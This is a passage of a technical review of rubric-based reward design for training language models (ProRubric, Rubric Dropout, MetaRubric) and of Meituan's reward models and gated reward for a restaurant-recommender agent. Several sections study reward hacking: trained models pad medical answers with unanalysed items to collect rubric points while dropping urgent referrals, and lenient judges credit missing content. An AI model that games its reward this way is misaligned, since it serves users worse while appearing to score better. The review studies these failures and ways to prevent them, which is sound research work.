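*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes more of the problem to the sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical questions, with three runs per reward, and measured coverage and appropriateness on HealthBench. Coverage is the score on detailed criteria written for each question, the kind of rubric used in training. Appropriateness is the score on criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. DeepSeek-V4-Pro judged both.

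Training on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In a repeat run tested along the way, most of the drop in appropriateness came in the first 50 of 300 steps. Given only the message "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,890 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which is that the referral should not be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care.

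When a reward adds up points for each criterion, the points don't depend on how hard the criterion is to meet. Deciding how urgent a case is takes medical judgment that a small model often lacks, but reminding a patient to drink water takes almost none. A model that gets the urgency wrong can make up the lost points with enough reminders. The researchers checked for this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescoring them. The last column uses their alternative reward, ProRubric.

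| Edit to the answer | Change in reward, sum | Change in reward, ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without analysing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend an unnecessary high-risk test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Remove the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the sum, removing the key advice changed the reward no more than rewording did.

### Criteria that count only together

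ProRubric sorts the criteria into two to five groups before training. Let q_i be 1 if the answer complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise. For group k, the score, the weight and the full reward are

S_k = product of q_i over the criteria in the group

W_k = sum of |w_i| over the criteria in the group

R = Σ W_k S_k / Σ W_k

A group therefore earns its whole weight if the answer meets all its criteria, and nothing if it misses one.

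Suppose a rubric for the feverish baby has two groups of criteria. The urgency group gives 10 points for saying when to go to hospital and 8 for asking the baby's age. The home-care group gives 5 for advice on fluids, 4 for light clothing and 3 for how to take a temperature.

| Answer | Sum | Grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Both urgency items, no home care | 18/30 = 0.60 | 18/30 = 0.60 |
| Asks the age and covers home care, but never mentions hospital | 20/30 = 0.67 | 12/30 = 0.40 |
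| Everything except how to take a temperature | 27/30 = 0.90 | 18/30 = 0.60 |

The sum ranks the answer that never mentions hospital above the one that does, and grouping reverses the order. But grouping also gives the third answer the same score as the first, although the third is clearly better. The third answer gets no credit for its home-care advice because it misses one item.

Points from one group can still make up for a failure in another. In the car accident rubric, recognizing the emergency has a weight of 59, possible causes 118, expected examinations 36 and clear communication 20. An answer that fails only the emergency group earns 174/233, or 75% of the reward.

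ProRubric also gives each group a failure clause, a condition that voids the group whatever else the answer contains. In the accident example, an answer that presents the situation as non-urgent voids the emergency group. A language model writes the groups and clauses, and the training judge returns one verdict per group.

| Training of the 4B model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length, characters |
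|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Grouping the original criteria recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and the full method recovered 10.8, which still left the model 17.3 points below where it started. An 8B model followed the same pattern, scoring 62.5 before training, 29.5 after training on the sum, and 45.8 with ProRubric.

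In the fourth row, the judge read the whole checklist and gave one score from 1 to 10, and the result was as good as ProRubric's. The improvement therefore did not require strict gates. A written list of qualities can guide the judge without a separate reward for each item.

### Length, data and judge

Halving the length limit cut the sum-trained model's answers by 42% but raised appropriateness only from 26.0 to 27.1. Length may still be part of the problem, because the shortened answers were more than twice as long as the untrained model's. Reweighting the criteria didn't help either. When the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria and removed the weight from formatting and duplicate ones, appropriateness was 25.3.

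To test the data, they fine-tuned the same model on RubricHub's example answers, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and the HealthBench score was level with ProRubric's. The rubric data can therefore produce a better medical model when it is used to select answers to imitate. However, the fine-tuned model lost 5.7 points on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

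A penalty for drifting from the untrained model also helped. With the sum, it restored appropriateness to 49.3 only when it was strong enough to keep coverage at 28.4, close to the starting point. With ProRubric, a penalty a quarter as strong gave 48.0 for appropriateness and 30.5 for coverage. This combination is a better compromise than ProRubric alone for a developer who cares most about the physicians' criteria.

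The size of the collapse depends heavily on the judge.

| Appropriateness according to | Untrained | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.1 | 26.0 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 33.7 | 14.4 | 20.3 |
| Doubao-lite, from the training judge's family | 78.0 | 69.8 | 75.9 |

All three rank the models in the same order, but training on the sum lowers the score by 28.1 points in the first row and 8.2 in the last. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's agreement with physicians was 0.62, close to the average physician's 0.65. When the judges compared answers without a rubric, both chose the untrained model's answers more often than the sum-trained model's. They disagreed about ProRubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose ProRubric's answers over the untrained model's in about two thirds of the decided pairs, while GPT-5.6-luna chose the untrained model's in 80%.

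These controls support the claim that adding up separate criteria does harm, but most of the loss remained after the researchers changed how the criteria were combined. Missing criteria, which Mahmoud and colleagues proposed as the cause, may explain part of the rest. Adding one criterion to every rubric raised the sum-trained model's score from 26.0 to 34.2 and ProRubric's from 36.8 to 43.1. The new criterion was that the model should answer the question, stay in scope and suit the user. This closely resembles what the physicians' criteria check, so some improvement was to be expected.

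### Where answers did not get worse

The researchers also trained models for science, dialogue and writing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 200 answers per domain on four general criteria, including whether the answer avoids padding. The table shows the change in scores from the untrained model.

| Domain | Sum | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 |
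| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 |

With the summed reward, answer quality fell in every domain except writing, and the researchers do not establish why writing was the exception. One difference is that naming an item without analysing it earned 7.3 points in medicine and 2.4 in dialogue, but nothing detectable in writing. It also earned nothing in science, where criteria ask for steps such as deriving a threshold energy, though the model could still gain points there by adding correct but unrequested material.

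Whether the science answers got worse is debatable. Comparing whole answers without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained model in nearly every decided pair, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred the untrained one in 90%. The trained answers were more complete but less focused, and the two judges weighed those qualities differently. ProRubric can be the worse choice when breadth is the goal. On ResearchQA, which rewards wide coverage of the scientific literature, it scored 61.1 against 62.9 for the sum.

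### Essential criteria and uneven scores

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter gate to close the gap that ProRubric leaves between groups. It labels each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if the answer only partly meets two or more essential criteria. If hospital advice were essential in the fever example, the answer without it would earn 0 instead of 0.40. On questions about images, the method beat a reward for verified final answers by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average over 15 tests. The method also replaces judges with programs where possible, so the gate may not account for the whole gain.

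Weights can also mislead when the judge gives a continuous score instead of a yes or no. Criteria that move the score further then count for more, as correctness did over format in ToolRL's total. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to correct this by using the true labels to give every criterion the same average effect. One judge then ranked only 70.3% of answer sets entirely correctly, down from 75.3%, partly because dividing a criterion's score by a small effect magnifies its noise. GDPO's separate normalization can also magnify noise when most of a score's variation is noise. Fan and colleagues got better rankings by limiting how far any one criterion could separate two answers.

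### Changing the rubric at every step

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same weaknesses to exploit throughout training. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, therefore remove a random share of the criteria at each step, always keeping at least three. With m_k = 1 for a kept criterion and 0 for a dropped one, the reward is

R = Σ m_k w_k s_k / Σ m_k w_k

The judge scores all rollouts for a question on the same criteria because GRPO compares their scores with each other. The researchers trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, then had the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models on separate questions. The table shows the average scores Claude gave late in training, over steps 400 to 600.

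| Model | Medicine, no dropout | Medicine, 30% | Medicine, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout slows the decline but doesn't prevent it. In science, the 8B model peaked at 67.5 without dropout and 69.8 with half the criteria dropped, then fell in both cases to the averages in the table. Stopping at the peak would have preserved more of the score than dropout did. To stop there, a developer needs a signal that the model has peaked, such as a stronger judge's scores or the probability gap that Mahmoud and colleagues measured.

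A dropout rate of 50% worked best in tests on the 8B medical model, and 60% was slightly worse than no dropout. The alternative of giving more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the score from 28.2 to 27.0.

Nearly all of these results come from single runs, and a gain seen in one run may not appear in another. The researchers repeated only one set-up, the 4B medical model with 50% dropout, which scored 26.2 in one run and 23.1 in another, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The larger gains in science are more convincing, but they also need repeating.

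Random dropping is less effective when several criteria repeat the same requirement. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, the requirement disappears in only 12.5% of steps. Yang and colleagues also tried dropping similar criteria as a block, so the requirement disappears in half of the steps. They report further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points, the largest in the later pair of 4B medical runs (25.9 against 23.1). In the earlier pair, block dropout did worse (25.1 against 26.2).

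### Credit for things that are not there

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly addresses the judge's errors. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after receiving a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still gives it credit.

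To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers from training and had GPT-5.5 delete the content that a credited criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements, the judges kept 93.1% and 95.0% of the credits, respectively. The required content therefore influenced the verdicts, but much less than it should have.

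MetaRubric has the judge give three scores for each criterion and counts only the lowest:

score = min(satisfaction, coverage, support)

Coverage measures whether the required information is present, satisfaction whether it fulfils the requirement, and support whether the evidence backs it. If the criterion requires a study's sample size and the answer gives the wrong number, coverage is high but satisfaction is low, so the answer gets little reward. Between stages of training, the method rewrites vague criteria and puts more weight on those that the policy keeps failing. On most tasks, a small model also tries to answer factual questions using only the response, which adds a reward that doesn't depend on the judge.

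The most useful test is PubMedQA, where the model answers yes, no or maybe to questions about medical research. The answers are known, so accuracy doesn't depend on a judge's opinion. In most of the other experiments with rubrics, the evaluators were language models.

| Model | Untrained | GRPO, fixed rubric and judge | Best other training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 52.6% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
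| Qwen3-8B | 44.2% | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 48.0% | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

MetaRubric's gains over GRPO are 6.0 to 20.4 points, but variants of GRPO that change the optimizer closed most of that gap. MetaRubric leads the best of them by 0.2 to 1.8 points, with one run per method. On HealthBench-Hard, which GPT-5.5 graded, MetaRubric beat GRPO by 2.5 to 3.2 points. Removing the evidence checks from the 4B version lowered that score by 1.22 points, while keeping the criteria and weights fixed lowered it by 3.17. Updating the rubric during training therefore seems to have contributed more than the stricter scoring from the evidence checks.

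## Building and testing reward models for recommender agents

The models in the rubric studies answered written questions and had no users to react to their answers. A recommender agent, which finds restaurants, hotels or products for people, gets feedback every time because each user either clicks on something or doesn't. Clicks are therefore the obvious outcome reward, but they leave a lot out. In May 2026, researchers at Meituan, a Chinese company that sells food delivery, travel and other local services, published RecRM-Bench, a dataset for training separate reward models for instruction following, factual consistency, relevance and user behaviour. The models they trained beat general-purpose language models in all four areas. The lead is convincing for relevance, but it is only about ten test answers each for instruction following and factual consistency. The behaviour model's lead is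 large, but it may not help much in training an agent.

### What a recommender agent does

An ordinary recommender system ranks items for a user using records of past clicks, ratings and purchases. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a system that works out what the user wants, plans how to find it, and revises its suggestions as it learns more. Many agents still end by showing a ranked list.

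Meituan's agent is called Xiaotuan. In *Meituan’s overseas push steadies investors despite second consecutive loss*, the journalist Lin quotes an example request from the company's chief executive. Two friends who work in different parts of Beijing have two hours for lunch and want a good Sichuan restaurant somewhere in between, with convenient parking. To answer, the agent needs map data, restaurant information and live table availability. Since July 2026, Xiaotuan can also book the table once the user confirms, according to *美团AI“小团”升级* (2026), an article on the Beijing news site 千龙网. Meituan's *Announcement of the Results* (2026) reports that customers increasingly use Xiaotuan for complex decisions of this kind.

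### Why clicks are a thin signal

*RecRM-Bench* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that users clicked or ordered 23.1% of the 4,163,922 items shown in its data. Three quarters of the lists got no clicks. We can't tell from a missing click whether the restaurant was too far away, the price was wrong or the user closed the app.

A missing click may not mean that the agent failed. In *Measuring User Success in Randomized Search Experiments* (2026), people judged 6,904 searches and rated 53.2% of those without a click as successful and 6.5% of those with a click as unsuccessful.

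A user who clicks one item does not necessarily reject the others. Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, studied logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. Among searches with at least one click, about two thirds had exactly one and only 1.2% had more than two, although most results were relevant. Position also affects clicks, since a phone screen typically fits only the first three results.

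Meituan's two percentages are hard to reconcile with this behaviour. The main behaviour dataset has 960,862 lists, with an average of about 4.3 items per list. If a quarter of those lists received all the clicks and orders, they averaged about four each. Meituan may have counted every item in a clicked list as clicked, or the two percentages may come from different samples. In the first case, the item labels would contain almost no information about which restaurant the user preferred.

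### Answers with one planted mistake

The four datasets have 1,073,779 entries in total, and user behaviour accounts for 96.5% of them.

| Dataset | Entries | Source of the labels | Agreement between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 8,422 | A judge model and planted violations | Kappa 0.66 overall |
| Factual consistency | 9,391 | A language model, guided by 2,000 hand-labelled answers | Not reported |
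| Relevance | 19,456 | GPT-4.1, guided by 2,000 hand-labelled pairs | Kappa 0.71 |
| User behaviour | 1,036,510 | Users' clicks and orders | – |

For instruction following, the researchers began with 68,096 real queries and answers from 30,430 users. Just over half of the queries combined several conditions. The team wrote a rubric with six dimensions:

- Role covers staying within the assistant's identity and scope.
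- Process covers carrying out the required steps in the required order.
- Format covers tags, layout and the order of elements.
- Constraints cover prohibitions and safety rules.
- Content quality covers accuracy, depth and leaving out what the instructions exclude.
- Style covers tone, wording and grammar.

A judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 on each of these dimensions and overall. Some kinds of failure were rare, so the researchers had a language model write 6,422 flawed copies of 2,000 fully compliant answers. Each copy fails on one dimension and is otherwise unchanged. For example, if the instructions require a list of restaurants before any general advice, a copy might put the advice first.

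The original and its copy are alike in most respects, so a reward model can't tell them apart by general polish. To check the contrast, three language models scored both versions, giving the originals an average of 4.45 and the copies 2.45. However, planted mistakes make up 76% of the dataset, and the mistakes a language model plants may differ from those an agent makes by itself.

Agreement between human and machine scores on the planted copies was lower for the overall score (weighted kappa of 0.66) than for each dimension (0.77 to 0.89). This modestly supports dividing the reward into dimensions, since graders can agree that an answer broke the format rules but disagree about how much that should lower the overall score.

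### Invented restaurants and unsupported claims

The instruction rubric includes accuracy, but Zeng and colleagues found that it missed many factual errors, so they built a second dataset that divides these errors into two kinds. An item hallucination is an invented merchant or product, or a detail that conflicts with the merchant's real data. A content hallucination is an unsupported or false claim in the rest of the text, such as misleading general advice.

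People first labelled 2,000 answers, and the researchers turned the patterns they found into a prompt for a language model. For each recommended item, the model finds the entry in the tools' output and compares the name, address, distance, rating, price and services with what the agent wrote. It reports only errors that could significantly affect the user's decision.

Of the 9,391 real answers, 3,066 contained item hallucinations, 1,188 contained content hallucinations and 6,165 contained neither. These counts imply that 1,028 answers had both kinds and only 160 had a content hallucination alone. If a reward model is trained on these answers, its training data will therefore contain very few cases in which every restaurant detail is right and only the general advice is wrong.

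More than a third of the answers had a serious error according to these labels. That would be a high rate for a working service, though the researchers may have deliberately sampled faulty answers. They don't report how often people agreed with the labels, so the labelling model may have flagged some errors wrongly.

### Matching items to requests

Each example in the relevance dataset has a query, one item and a label for how well they match: irrelevant (22% of pairs), weakly relevant (41%) or fully relevant (37%). The pairs come from six kinds of service. Dining is the largest at 35%, and healthcare is the smallest at 5%.

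The rating considers category first. An item in the wrong category is irrelevant, even if it meets every other condition. An item in the right category is weakly relevant if the brand, location or another condition doesn't match, and fully relevant only if everything matches. The prompt also defines vague terms with numbers. "Nearby" means within 5 kilometres, a "high rating" is at least 4.0, short delivery takes at most 40 minutes, and a price may exceed the budget by up to 10%.

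In the lunch example, a Sichuan restaurant halfway between the two offices but without parking would be weakly relevant, and so would one with parking on the far side of the city. The three levels don't distinguish a close match from a poor one if both are in the right category.

The team used 2,000 human-labelled pairs to align GPT-4.1 with human judgment, then had the model label the rest. On held-out pairs, people and the model chose the same level 77% of the time. Most disagreements involved the middle level. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71% for that level, 79% for irrelevant pairs and 81% for fully relevant pairs.

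### A million reactions

Each entry in the behaviour data contains a user's profile, the query, the recommended items and what the user did. The profile covers demographics, zodiac sign, spending power, long-term preferences and the current time and place. The data is split into 960,862 entries for predicting whether a user will respond to a list and 75,648 for ranking the items within a list.

These labels require no judge, but they depend on what Meituan chose to show. An agent in training may suggest a restaurant that the existing system would never have shown that user, so the logs contain no reaction to learn from.

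Zeng and colleagues expect the ranking data to reduce position bias, although their training losses don't correct for an item's position. This omission may make little difference, since Yu and colleagues found that a standard position correction produced rankings no better than raw clicks did on the Baidu data. Their own method, which also corrects for lists with many good results, raised a standard measure of ranking quality from 0.495 to 0.502.

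### Five reward models

The researchers trained one model for each of the first three datasets and two for user behaviour.

| Reward model | Base model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Qwen3-8B | Rubric and answer | Reasons and scores from 1 to 5 |
| Factual consistency | Qwen3-8B | Tool replies and answer | List of errors, which may be empty |
| Relevance | Qwen3-14B | Query and item | Reason and a score of 0, 1 or 2 |
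| Item ranking | Qwen3-Reranker-0.6B | Profile, query and one item | Score for how likely the user is to choose it |
| Behaviour prediction | Qwen3-0.6B | Profile, query and whole list | 1 for interested, 0 for not |

All five models learn by minimizing cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct output. The loss is 0.22 when a model gives the correct label a probability of 0.8, and 1.61 when it gives a probability of 0.2. For the first three models, the correct output is text, so they learn to reproduce the labeller's explanations along with the verdicts. The tests check only the verdicts, which is a gap given Lai and colleagues' findings about judges' reasons.

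The ranking model combines two losses:

L = L_cls + λ × L_rank

L_cls penalizes wrong predictions of whether the user clicked each item, taken separately. L_rank compares the items in the list and penalizes giving the chosen item a low share of the total probability. Suppose three restaurants have scores of 2, 1 and 0. Their shares are e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. L_rank is 0.41 if the user chose the first restaurant and 1.41 if the user chose the second. The weight λ sets how much L_rank counts.

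The agent calls tools before it answers, but these models score only its final output. RecRM-Bench therefore divides the reward by qualities of that output rather than by steps. The accuracy of the scores is a separate question from how Meituan combined them to train an agent.

### Accuracy against simple alternatives

The researchers compared their models with seven untuned set-ups based on GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen3-Max and Meituan's own LongCat models, all from 2025. The last column of the table shows the estimated score of a program that always gives the most common label, assuming the test sets have the same mix of labels as the full datasets. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers chose the test sets.

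| Task | Best untuned model | Trained model | Always the commonest label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 64.84% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 72.66% | – |
| Factual consistency | 67.34% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 70.71% | 66% |
| Relevance | 79.26% (GPT-4.1) | 89.36% | 41% |
| Item ranking | 62.48% (LongCat-Flash-Chat) | 86.78% | – |
| Behaviour prediction | 47.80% (DeepSeek-V3.2) | 77.78% | 75% |

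The first two tests appear to be small. The instruction scores in the table match 93 and 83 correct answers out of 128, and the factual scores match 210 and 200 out of 297. With so few answers, a difference of ten could be due to chance. The researchers describe 8 billion parameters as the best size for the instruction model, but that version's lead over the 14-billion one corresponds to two answers.

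Adding the planted violations to the training data raised instruction accuracy from 57.03% to 72.66%, or by 20 answers. Format and role improved most, by 11 and 9 percentage points. Content quality improved by one answer, and style fell by one. If the test set also contains planted violations, part of the overall gain may come from learning how the language model plants them. Each fully compliant answer has an average of about three flawed copies, so near-duplicates could appear in both training and test data unless the researchers kept each answer and its copies in the same set.

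### What the behaviour score measures

The 30-point gap on behaviour prediction is the largest in the table and the most misleading, because a program that always predicts no click would score about 75%. Every untuned model scored below that, and the trained model scored less than 3 points above it.

A better measure here is AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen clicked list scores higher than a randomly chosen unclicked one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing gives 50% and perfect ordering gives 100%.

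Suppose a model scores eight lists. The two that users clicked score 0.30 and 0.20, and the other six score 0.25, 0.10, 0.10, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05. The clicked list scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible pairs of a clicked and an unclicked list, so the AUC is 92%. If the model predicts a click only for scores above 0.5, it never predicts one and its accuracy is 75%. A program that always predicts no click has the same accuracy but an AUC of 50%.

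The untuned models had AUCs between 45% and 52%, so they could hardly tell clicked lists from unclicked ones. They also predicted interest far too often. If a quarter of the test lists had clicks and the AUC was calculated from yes-or-no answers, DeepSeek-V3.2's scores imply that it predicted interest for about 61% of clicked lists and 57% of unclicked ones. The trained model learned a good deal from the data, reaching an AUC of 81.46%.

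A reward model that predicts orders well may still be of little use for training, because methods like GRPO compare only answers to the same request. A hungry office worker at noon may order something no matter which noodle shop is listed first, while someone browsing at midnight may order nothing. A model that has learned only this difference between users will have a high AUC across all users, but it will give every answer to the office worker the same score and so provide no training signal.

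The ranking test comes closer to the comparison that matters because it includes a hit rate, which is how often the item the user chose is among the model's top one, three or five, averaged over those three cut-offs. The trained model's hit rate was 83.67% and the untuned LongCat-Flash-Chat's was 82.93%, a much smaller gap than the one between their AUCs of 86.32% and 54.93%. Hit rate is lenient for short lists. A random ordering of four items would average 67%, because it puts the chosen item first 25% of the time, in the top three 75% of the time and in the top five always.

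AUC may have risen sharply with almost no gain in hit rate because the ranking model mainly learned which users and requests lead to clicks. Ties could also explain the result. The prompt allows only yes or no, so several items in a list could tie, and the hit rate would then depend on how the test orders them. A clearer test would give the behaviour model two different lists for the same user and request, and check whether it ranks the one the user responds to higher.

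### False alarms about facts

For factual consistency, the paper reports accuracy and F1. In this task, F1 normally combines the errors that a model correctly flags (TP), its false alarms (FP) and the errors it misses (FN):

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In all eight rows of the results, F1 equals 2a/(1 + a), where a is accuracy. For the trained model, 2 × 0.7071 / 1.7071 gives 0.828, matching the reported 82.84%. Unless a model makes no mistakes, this relation holds only if the calculation includes no true negatives, which here would be sound answers that the model correctly does not flag. Sound answers make up about two thirds of the dataset, so the researchers probably counted every correct verdict as a true positive. Their F1 is therefore accuracy converted to a higher number, and it doesn't show how often the model raises false alarms.

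That rate matters because two models with the same accuracy can make opposite mistakes. A model that never flags anything would be correct about 66% of the time but miss every invented restaurant. Another model could have the same accuracy while catching most inventions and wrongly flagging many sound answers.

The failure analysis suggests which mistakes are more common. The researchers sorted the errors of "state-of-the-art models" without saying whether these included their own.

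| Error | Item details | General content | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarm | 56.6% | 16.1% | 72.7% |
| Missed hallucination | 20.2% | 7.1% | 27.3% |

The trained model is wrong on 29.3% of answers. If its errors follow the same pattern and the test has the same mix of answers as the dataset, false alarms would make up 21.3% of all answers and missed hallucinations 8.0%. The model would then flag about a third of the sound answers and miss about a quarter of the faulty ones. Meituan used this model as a gate in training its agent, so a sound answer would lose its whole reward whenever the model falsely flagged it. The agent could avoid some false alarms by giving fewer details about each restaurant, but this would make its answers less useful.

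Zeng and colleagues attribute the errors to models not checking the answer rigorously against the item's data. Names, prices, ratings and distances are structured fields, so ordinary programs could check many of them, much as ThinkingBox compares database records. The reward model would then be needed mainly to check descriptions and general claims.

### Conflicting figures and a single platform

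Two of the trained models have different scores in different parts of the paper. The behaviour model's accuracy is 77.78% in the main comparison, but in the comparison of model sizes it is 70.17% with 0.6 billion parameters, 70.30% with 8 billion and 42.63% with 14 billion. Always predicting no click would score above 70%. The researchers suggest that the largest model overfitted noise in the data, but 42.63% is so low that a failed training run or a badly chosen threshold is also plausible.

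Relevance accuracy is 89.36% in one table and 84.72% in the other for a model of the same size. Relevance is the strongest of the results, since even the lower figure is more than 5 points above GPT-4.1's 79.26% and about twice the accuracy of always choosing the most common label. But GPT-4.1 produced most of the labels, so the score mainly measures how well a smaller model reproduces GPT-4.1's judgments after they were aligned with people's, with 77% agreement. The remaining relevance errors often involved requests with several conditions (34.4%) or mistaken categories (25%). In one case, a model rated a general seafood buffet as weakly relevant to a search for a Japanese buffet, when the correct label was irrelevant.

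All the data come from Meituan. The 5-kilometre rule for "nearby" suits a city with many restaurants but would work badly in a rural area. The behaviour models also rely on profile details that another company may not have. The dataset is public, so other companies can retrain the models on their own labels.

The researchers also sampled the four kinds of data separately and don't report all four scores for the same answers, so the data don't show how often users clicked on a restaurant that the agent had described falsely. Meituan could run its factual check on the answers in the click logs to find out, and to see how many errors a reward for clicks alone would reinforce.

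## Training a recommender agent on a combined reward

The simplest way to train a language model for recommendation is to reward it for how high the right product appears in a list of results. *Rec-R1* (Lin, Wang and Qian, 2025) did this and got large gains without weakening the model's ability to follow instructions. Meituan's RecRM-RL instead combines the scores of its reward models, and gives no reward to an answer that breaks an instruction or makes a false claim. Zeng and colleagues report that this improved predicted user behaviour by 19%, but they don't report how often the trained agent still invents restaurants. Better evidence for this kind of gate comes from a different recommender, where a gated reward clearly beat a sum of the same scores.

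### One ranking score as the reward

Lin and colleagues trained a model to write text for an existing recommender system, which stays fixed. In their main task, a shopper types a query, the model rewrites it, and a search engine ranks the products. The reward is NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain), which runs from 0 to 1 and rises as the right products move up the list. If there is only one right product, at position p, NDCG is 1/log₂(p + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.5 for third and 0.25 for fifteenth.

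The model was Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, trained with GRPO. The table gives results with a keyword-matching search engine, as NDCG averaged over four product categories and multiplied by 100.

| Who wrote the query | Short queries (ESCI) | Long requests (Amazon-C4) |
|---|---|---|
| The shopper | 17.8 | 7.5 |
| The untrained model | 19.2 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4o | 26.1 | 12.4 |
| The trained model | 32.4 | 19.7 |

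The method also sorted a given list of products better than GPT-4o on average (58.5 against 56.2), although GPT-4o was better on video games. In the third task, the model had to predict a user's next purchase. When that product was missing from the training data, the model put it in the top ten 6.0% of the time, compared with 3.7% for the best standard method. The standard methods were slightly better on products that were in the training data.

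The paper overstates the trained model's lead over Search-R1 on long requests. It reports an average of 26.0 for the trained model and 10.3 for Search-R1, with both described as using the same keyword search. But the 26.0 matches the trained model's results with a stronger search engine. When both use keyword search, the trained model still has a large lead, 19.7 to 10.3.

Training on this single score did not make the model worse at following instructions. Its score on IFEval, which tests this, rose from 58.2 to 60.1, whereas fine-tuning the same model to imitate GPT-4o's queries cut it to between 30.5 and 35.0. Lin and colleagues also tried adding rewards for correct format and for retrieving products in the right category, which barely changed average NDCG on short queries (from 32.4 to 32.2). They don't report format or category scores, so the added rewards may or may not have improved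 either one.

A single ranking score suits this task because the user never reads what the model writes. When a shopper typed "play station 3", the trained model added storage sizes, "Blu-ray", and both "used" and "new", which helped the search engine find the right products. A recommender agent also writes the reply that the user reads, so an invented detail can send the user to a restaurant that doesn't exist.

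### How RecRM-RL combines the scores

Meituan's agent is a trained version of Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model. It alternates between reasoning and calling tools, then gives the user a short text and a ranked list. The training method is GSPO, which, like GRPO, compares several rollouts of the same prompt. RecRM-RL scores each final answer in four stages:

1. The instruction model checks compliance. C_inst is 0 if the answer violates the required format and 1 otherwise.
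2. The factual model looks for invented or contradictory claims. C_consist is 1 only if it finds none.
3. The relevance model scores how well the items match the request, giving R_relev.
4. If R_relev is above a threshold τ, the ranking and behaviour models add R_rank and R_beh, which estimate how much the user will like the items and whether the user will respond.

The last three scores each run from 0 to 1, and the full reward is

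R = C_inst × C_consist × (α × R_relev + β × [1 if R_relev > τ, otherwise 0] × (R_rank + R_beh))

where α and β are weights. The first two factors are gates on the whole reward, and the threshold is a gate on part of it, like the conditioned length reward in the GDPO experiments.

None of these terms scores a tool call, so RecRM-RL splits the reward by aspects of quality rather than by step. A wasteful search therefore doesn't lower the agent's reward if the final answer is good. Zeng and colleagues chose this design because the final output determines how well the system performs, although they call process-level rewards crucial for stable training in their introduction.

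*Shopping Companion* (2026) instead uses separate rewards for the use of each tool. This design follows from an analysis of a GPT-5 shopping agent's failures, which had two main causes. The agent either invented a preference early on, which led to a series of later errors, or failed to check products properly against the user's requirements.

### Three answers to one request

This example applies the formula to the request for a Sichuan lunch between two offices with convenient parking. The description of the method gives no values for the weights or the threshold, so the example uses α = 0.4, β = 0.3, τ = 0.5 and invented scores.

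| Answer | Factual gate | Relevance | Ranking | Behaviour | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real restaurant halfway, with parking | Pass | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 |
| Popular restaurant halfway, no parking | Pass | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.20 |
| Invented restaurant with everything the users want | Fail | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |

All three answers pass the instruction gate. The first scores 0.4 × 1.0 + 0.3 × (0.6 + 0.5) = 0.73. The second gets only its relevance points, 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, because its relevance score of 0.5 is not above the threshold. It would score 0.71 without the threshold, nearly as much as the first. Without the factual gate, the answer with the invented restaurant would score highest, at 0.94.

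The threshold makes the reward very sensitive to small differences in relevance. If the relevance model had given the second answer 0.51, the answer's reward would have been 0.71 instead of 0.20. Meituan's relevance labels have three levels, and the middle one would fall at 0.5 if the levels were spread evenly from 0 to 1. People and the labelling model also disagreed most on the middle level.

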